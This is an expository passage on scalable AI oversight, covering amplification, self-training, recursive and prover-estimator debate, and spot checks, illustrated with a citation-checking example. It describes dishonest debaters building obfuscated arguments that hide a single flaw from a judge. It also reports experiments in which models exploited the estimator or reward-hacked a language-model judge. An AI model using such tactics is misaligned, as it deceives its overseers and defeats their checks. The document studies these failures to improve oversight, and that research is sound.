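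The higher levels were difficult to train because whenever the model improved, the summaries it passed upwards changed, and the higher levels received text unlike what they had trained on. Wu and colleagues therefore trained the lowest level first, and found that more training there generally improved the level above as well. Training on the whole tree was no better than training on one batch of passages and the merge above it, and the last large model they trained on whole trees was noticeably worse than the one before. They had no good explanation and couldn't rule out a bug or bad luck. They also found that people agreed less about which summary was better when the input summaries were less coherent, so poor summaries low in the tree can also make the feedback higher up less reliable.

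Repeated training can entrench a habit. After some reinforcement learning, for example, Wu and colleagues' model strongly favoured summaries that began by saying that a character "reflects". They started each new run from the latest version trained on human-written summaries, rather than from the model with this habit. They also never distilled the whole tree into one model, so their study shows how errors pass up a tree and into its feedback, but not what many complete rounds of amplification and training would do.

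### Self-training on harder and harder problems

More recent experiments have run many rounds, mostly without a tree of subtasks. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) had very small models answer problems slightly harder than any in their training data, trained them on those answers, and then raised the difficulty again. This is close to distillation alone, since the new training answers come from the model generalizing slightly beyond its training data instead of from an amplified system.

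On some tasks, errors stayed rare without any filtering of the model's answers. A model that began with 16-digit sums, written with the last digit first, reached 100 digits with almost perfect accuracy. With sums in the usual order, accuracy began to fall after a few rounds and then collapsed. Many wrong answers were too short, so Lee and colleagues discarded answers much shorter than the longest in their batch. With this filter, a model that started with 10-digit sums was still over 98% accurate at lengths up to 70 digits after 60 rounds.

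Multiplication needed a stronger filter. Lee and colleagues trained five models from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four of them agreed. When multiplying five-digit by six-digit numbers, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the kept answers were right. After seven rounds without filtering, a model got 13.7% of multiplications of two six-digit numbers right, compared with nearly all of them when both filters were used.

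Those five models are much closer to Christiano's separate draws than five copies of one model would be. Lee and colleagues could also discard every problem on which the models disagreed and generate new ones, because training doesn't require an answer to every question. The editor doesn't have that option when she needs a verdict on citation 412. The remaining risk is that the models agree mostly on the easier problems and learn too little from the hard ones.

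Their wrong answers also lasted longer than those of Christiano and colleagues, because each round added new answers to the training data and kept the old ones without recomputing them with the better model. This may partly explain why unfiltered training collapsed. But the original problems with correct answers also stayed in the data throughout.

A reliable check on each answer can keep errors out of the training data. In *LADDER* (2025), a model writes simpler variants of a hard problem, then simpler variants of those, until it reaches some it can solve, and it learns from the answers that pass a check. The variants are practice problems whose answers aren't combined to solve the original, so a wrong answer can do harm only if it passes the check. According to the paper, training on problems beyond a model's ability can make it collapse, which is why the variants start easy.

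But keeping errors out doesn't guarantee that a model will keep getting more capable. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) describes a model that trained on its own answers to small text-editing problems, with an exact program to check them. It improved every round, but the gains didn't accelerate. Given many attempts at each problem, the original model solved more problems than the trained one in every experiment. Training had mostly made the model quicker at finding answers it could already find.

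Longer training can also stop helping. In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026), the model Qwen3-14B raised its average score on four sets of competition math problems from 21.4% to 66.4% after 30 steps of training on its own output. After 50 steps it scored 65.2%, and its answers were about a quarter longer. Two of the four scores had fallen slightly and two had risen slightly, so this looks more like a plateau than a collapse.

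## Can a faulty branch be found without checking the whole tree?

Some errors will survive both voting and training. If the editor doubts a root answer, rechecking all 1,000 citations would take as long as doing the work herself, so she needs a quicker way to trace the mistake from the root.

### Following a disagreement to one leaf

Suppose two models each answer all 1,111 questions in the editor's citation tree. At the root, one answers that every citation is right and the other that some citation is wrong. Both merge answers with the same AND, so they must also disagree about at least one of the ten parts. A program finds such a part, then a batch within it on which they disagree, then a citation within that batch. The editor opens the source for that citation and learns which model is mistaken. If she knows that at least one of the two never errs, she also knows which root answer is right.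 With ten models, at least one of which never errs, nine such checks are always enough to find the right root answer, because each check eliminates a model.

An early proposal for handling a mixture of good and bad predictors applies this search to HCH. Each person in the tree either answers her question X directly or writes two subquestions, Y and Z. One copy of the tree answers Y, and another uses that answer to answer Z, which settles X. If two predictors disagree about X, the search first checks whether they expect the person at X to do the same thing. If they don't, someone can give X to a real person and observe what that person does. Otherwise, the search moves on to Y and then Z. It can therefore find a bad choice of subquestions as well as a bad answer.

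The search works only if the predictors have a definite answer to every question it might reach and those questions are safe to ask a person. The disagreement must also show at the root. If two models both answer "no" because of citation 30, nobody will notice that they disagree about citation 871. The search cannot find a mistake that both models make, because there is no disagreement to follow.

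An honest model can also lose if it makes a mistake. Suppose it correctly rejects the invented source but wrongly rejects citation 412. The models then disagree in two places, and if the program follows the disagreement to 412, the honest model loses. It would do better if it could choose which disagreement to pursue.

### Letting opponents choose the path

In *recursive debate*, two opponents carry out the search. Debater A answers a question and supports the answer with subclaims. Debater B chooses one to challenge, A supports it with further subclaims, and they continue until they reach a claim that a person can judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. The debaters have to write out only the disputed path, so neither needs to answer all 1,111 questions in advance.

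For example, A might submit a large change to a program, and B might claim that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. A traces the calculation, and B objects to one library call. A cites the library's documentation, and B replies that it describes a different version from the one installed. The judge only has to check which version is installed.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how much the judge has to read. In a tree of ANDs and ORs, the debater who says that an AND is false points to a false child, and the debater who says that an OR is true points to a true one. Repeating this down the tree leads to a single input, and the judge reads only one bit per level plus that input. For deep circuits, the judge can read less if one debater writes down the value of every gate and the other points to a gate whose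 value doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge then reads about log₂ s + 3 bits for a circuit with s gates, or about 23 bits for a million gates.

These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who always know which branch is faulty. A real debater may know that one of the 1,000 citations is bad without knowing which. If she chooses branches at random, she will reach the bad citation in about one of every 1,000 debates.

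### An argument whose flaw nobody can locate

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people about physics problems. Dishonest debaters at first dodged questions and used ambiguous words, and the researchers stopped much of this with stricter rules. One rule, *cross-examination*, lets a debater question a copy of her opponent saved at the moment the opponent made a claim. In the debates between people, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that moment took the copy's place. But dishonest debaters could still often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they were studying.

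A debater can build such an *obfuscated argument* by picking a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. She argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies her answer, then defends each of these statements in the same way.

A version in formal logic shows why the flaw is hard to find. Suppose the debater wants to prove a false claim F. She picks a statement A that neither side can settle, and claims that A is true and that A implies F. If A is true, it can't imply F, so the second claim is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, since in logic a false statement implies anything. So exactly one claim is false, but finding out which would require settling A. She can split each claim again using another unsettled statement. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, only one of which is false, and both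 debaters consider each claim equally likely to be the false one.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps that must all hold, and one is wrong, but neither debater can tell which. The honest debater may be sure from a separate calculation that the conclusion is false, but she can only give each step a 1% chance of being wrong. If she challenges one at random, she loses 99 times in 100. The judge would have to check 95 steps for a 95% chance of finding the flaw. A single wrong step is enough to break the argument, and the dishonest debater exploits this by using so many steps that any particular one is unlikely to be wrong.

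An honest argument of 100 steps can look the same to a judge as a dishonest one with a single hidden flaw. In both cases, the opponent says there is probably a mistake somewhere but can't say where. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is right, but so is nearly every step in the dishonest one. Suppose half the arguments she sees are sound and half contain one flaw. If she checks 50 random steps and finds nothing wrong, the chance that the argument is sound rises only from 50% to 67%. If she checks 90 and finds nothing wrong, it rises to 91%.

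Barnes and Christiano had this difficulty with their own honest arguments. Two of the arguments had about 30 claims each with less than half of the tree filled in. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

Some obfuscated arguments are easier to recognise than others. Fast tests can show that the number RSA-2048 is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater could argue that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. An opponent who always knew which half was false could use that knowledge to factor the number, which is far harder than testing whether it is prime. The honest debater could explain this to the judge, who would then not expect her to find the flaw. In physics, however, the honest debater may distrust an argument only because she has solved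 many similar problems and this approach feels wrong, which is hard to justify to a layperson.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust a large argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it contains many flaws. They believed that many important decisions couldn't be justified by either kind of argument. Iterated amplification has a similar problem, although it has no debaters. If a decomposition includes questions the model can't answer, it may return a wrong result that looks right until somebody checks the whole tree.

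### Writing out every step for a person to judge

One way to prevent obfuscation is to give up recursion. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), debater A writes out the whole computation, debater B points to one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In the citation check, A would list all 1,000 verdicts, B would name one, and the editor would open one source. B can find a false step because a person could judge every step, and B can go through all the steps and predict each judgment.

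The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the debaters and the judge. The number of human judgments stays fixed no matter how long the computation is. The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than solving the problem would take, even against an opponent who uses far more.

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so in an extended version, A predicts the probability of each answer. B can then challenge a probability, and the judge tests it by collecting several human answers.

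The main assumption is that the problem can be split into steps a person can judge, and that the debaters can write out and check all of them. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* defends the first half by arguing that human judgment and an AI's reasoning are both computations, so there should be some way to spell out the AI's reasoning in steps a person can follow. But a model may use shortcuts learned from an enormous amount of data, and an explanation in such steps could then be far too long to write.

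Suppose an AI debater, A, solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each step takes another 1,000 steps to explain to a person. The full explanation has a million steps. With recursion, A lists its 1,000 steps, the opposing debater, B, picks one, and A explains only that one, for a total of 2,000 steps. But this makes obfuscation possible again. If A makes 1,000 definite claims that neither debater can check directly, and one of them is false, B doesn't know which to pick and again needs all million steps.

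The same post suggests letting B challenge A to solve similar problems to which B already knows the answers. In the factoring example, B could multiply two large primes, give A the result, and ask which side of some number the smaller factor lies on. If A does no better than guessing, the judge has reason to distrust A's claims about RSA-2048. The idea only works for some kinds of problem, because B can't always create a similar one with a known answer.

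### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept recursion but gave the challenger an easier task. The challenger no longer has to find the flaw, and only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. In a July 2026 revision, which corrected an error in the original main theorem, the debate works like this:

1. The *prover*, Alice, answers the main question yes or no. The *estimator*, Bob, gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward if a random draw with Bob's probability matches her answer.
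2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the question into subclaims.
3. Bob says how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities makes each subclaim true or false, and the merge rule turns the results into an answer, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. If Alice called Bob's earlier probability too low, she receives this answer minus that probability. If she called it too high, she receives the reverse, and if she called it about right, she receives nothing. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.
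5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 until they reach a claim that a person can judge. That person's verdict then replaces the random draw. Alice has to supply the evidence for this last claim without seeing the rest of the debate, so she can't tailor it to her argument.

The stakes rise at every level, so a contradiction near the leaves costs Bob more than one near the root.

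Bob can defeat the 100-step argument without finding its one hidden flaw. He can say that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which gives each step a 99% probability of being true and the conclusion a probability of zero. Alice then gets no initial reward for defending the conclusion. If she has no idea where the flaw is and says that 99% is too low for one step, she gains 0.01 with a probability of 99% and loses 0.99 with a probability of 1%, for an average of zero. Saying that 99% is too high doesn't help her either.

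### What the guarantee covers

The theorem has one part for honest provers and another for dishonest ones. Let d be the number of levels in the tree and ρ (rho) the assumed limit on how quickly errors can grow from one level to the next. If Alice can correctly answer every question in her tree, and errors there stay within that limit, she can expect a reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ whatever Bob does. The theorem allows these conditions to fail on a small share of the questions.

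For any Alice, honest or not, there is also a Bob who uses only moderately more computation and limits her average reward to about 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of main questions she answers correctly. If she gets 10% of them wrong, she loses about a tenth of the reward she could have had. This limit holds even if her arguments are obfuscated and errors in them grow quickly. She should therefore learn to answer correctly, as long as training gives Bob time to adapt to each version of her.

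The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so an editor who watches one debate can't conclude from the score that its answer is right, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge.

The theorem also proves only that a suitable Bob exists. The proof starts with a Bob who considers every answer equally likely and corrects him whenever Alice could tell his probabilities from the truth. Nobody could train Bob this way, because each correction requires the true answers. The bound on his size includes a factor of 8 to the power of q, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. For ten subclaims, as in the citation tree, that factor is about a billion, so the bound is practical only when each claim is split into a few subclaims.

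### Which arguments are stable?

*Stability* limits how fast errors can grow. A split is ρ-stable if the parent's chance of being wrong is at most ρε whenever each subanswer's chance of being wrong is at most ε, however the errors are correlated. The table shows the smallest ρ for several merges. The value for two-thirds support comes from the paper, where the question is whether most studies show that a drug works. The other values follow from the definition.

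| Merge | True state of the subclaims | Smallest ρ |
|---|---|---|
| AND of ten | All true | 10 |
| AND of ten | One false | 1 |
| OR of ten | One true | 1 |
| Majority of many | 90% in favour | 2.25 |
| Majority of many | Two-thirds in favour | 4 |
| Majority of many | 51% in favour | 51 |

An AND of ten true subclaims has ρ = 10 because, in the worst case, each subclaim's error spoils the result on a different occasion. If two-thirds of the studies are in favour, a quarter of those in favour must be wrong at once to reverse the majority. If a random quarter of them is wrong with probability 4ε, each one is wrong with probability ε, so ρ is 4.

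A claim can be stable even when a single lie would reverse it. Suppose a claim is an OR over ten archives, and only one surviving document supports it. A lie about that document reverses the answer, yet ρ is 1, because the parent is no more likely to be wrong than the subanswer about the document. Bob can't cast much doubt on the claim without casting as much doubt on the document, and Alice can move the debate directly to it.

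Bob can hide his doubts much better in the citation tree. Suppose all 1,000 citations are right, but he says there is a 50% chance that exactly one is wrong. This gives each part a 5% chance of containing the error, each batch 0.5% and each citation 0.05%. His numbers are consistent at every level, and when the editor opens a source and finds that it supports the sentence, Bob's estimate for that citation is off by only 0.05 percentage points.

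The protocol compensates by multiplying the stakes by ρ, here 10, at each level. It still rewards honesty, but Alice's guaranteed reward is only 1/10,000 of the final stake. Training would need on the order of 1,000 (10³) debates to get a useful signal, which is no better than challenging citations at random. If every merge were instead a majority with 90% support, about 11 (2.25³) debates would be enough.

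### How often will arguments be stable?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues think stability is a natural requirement when human judgments are uncertain, because people should distrust a conclusion that depends on the exact combination of many imprecise claims. In their programming example, Alice can test a program so thoroughly that it probably works even if Bob doubts each test. She needs only one stable argument for a true answer, even if every other argument for it is unstable. For mathematics, where one wrong step can invalidate a proof, they suggest that debaters could write computer-checked proofs and use the protocol for everything else.

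*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the first version, also reported a proof that a stable argument exists whenever there is enough independent evidence for the claims at the leaves. The proof used majority votes, much like von Neumann's method for unreliable circuits. But the evidence has to be independent, and three newspapers that report the same trial result, for example, may all have copied one press release. Brown-Cohen and Irving regarded it as an open question whether a judge can tell if evidence is independent.

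In a comment on the summary, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She understood the 2025 definition of stability to rule out any argument in which errors can accumulate, including proofs. The corrected definition allows such arguments, but the citation tree shows that the protocol may then do no better than random checks.

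She also pointed out that a judge can always avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but she thought the hard part was doing this without rejecting honest arguments too. Prover-estimator debate doesn't solve this problem, because an honest Alice who has only unstable arguments will lose on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation for the sake of safety. They argue that the protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones.

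Barnes thought her honest physics debaters might have used poor tactics and missed more stable arguments built on independent lines of evidence. She also hoped for a protocol that could detect when debaters understand an argument well enough to tell which branch would contain a flaw. Debaters can tell this for the proof behind a primality test, but not for a search for unknown factors. Such a protocol would also let honest debaters use some long, unstable arguments.

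Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes two similar models with the same knowledge, and that the result won't hold if Alice is much stronger. He also agreed that systematic human bias is a serious problem. If people tend to believe cheerful claims, Alice can choose cheerful subclaims, and Bob loses whether he follows the truth or the bias.

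### Spot checks without an opponent

If a result can survive some wrong answers, the judge may not need a debate. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study how a single untrusted AI can convince a judge of the result of a long computation involving many human judgments. They call the computation *robust* if changing a small share ε of those judgments never changes the result. The AI commits to a list of questions and answers and proves that the result follows from a list very close to it. The judge then checks a few entries. In one version, the number of human judgments needed for checking is proportional to 1/ε, however many the whole computation uses. This version protects only against a cheating AI with limited computing power.

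Random checks work here because the AI would have to falsify many answers to change the result. If more than 5% of the answers are wrong, 59 random checks will find at least one of them about 95% of the time. But one wrong answer can reverse the finding that all 1,000 citations are right, and a few can reverse a close majority vote, so neither result is robust. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no method of this kind works for every computation. If the result depends on every answer, the judge may have to check them all.

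### Experiments in 2026

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play prover-estimator debate. Two copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model from Meta, debated answers to multiple-choice questions about long passages, while larger models judged the leaves. Training did not reliably lead to truthful arguments. The debaters either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play.

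The theorem doesn't show that training will find a good estimator, Bob, and in Guan and Hou's experiment it didn't. They argue that the cause is a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, not just the models' size, but a test with one-billion-parameter models can't establish that. Even before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. The protocol rewards the estimator when the prover, Alice, loses, but Guan and Hou trained it to make accurate estimates instead. To meet the stability requirement, they took a majority vote over repeated checks of each leaf. This makes the leaf verdicts more reliable but doesn't stop errors from growing when Alice's subclaims are merged.

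Debates without an estimator have given better results. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* trained models on mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge. When a single model was trained to maximize the judge's scores, those scores kept rising while the model's accuracy peaked early and then fell. When two models debated, scores and accuracy could both rise. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with having one AI argue for an answer, on problems in code, logic and mathematics. Debate helped only if the judge was above a certain level of ability.

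Neither result shows that debaters can handle obfuscated arguments. Irving wrote in 2025 that experiments since the 2020 study had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes wanted experiments in which well-trained judges study each debate closely, and which test whether debate gives the right answer with very high reliability, not just whether it beats a baseline.

Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, suggested a test of how often people can find stable arguments. Two debaters would see a textbook's proof, hidden from the judge, and argue about whether it uses a particular theorem. A dishonest debater could offer a correct proof that uses different methods, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally choose. Pfau didn't know what independent evidence about that choice would look like.
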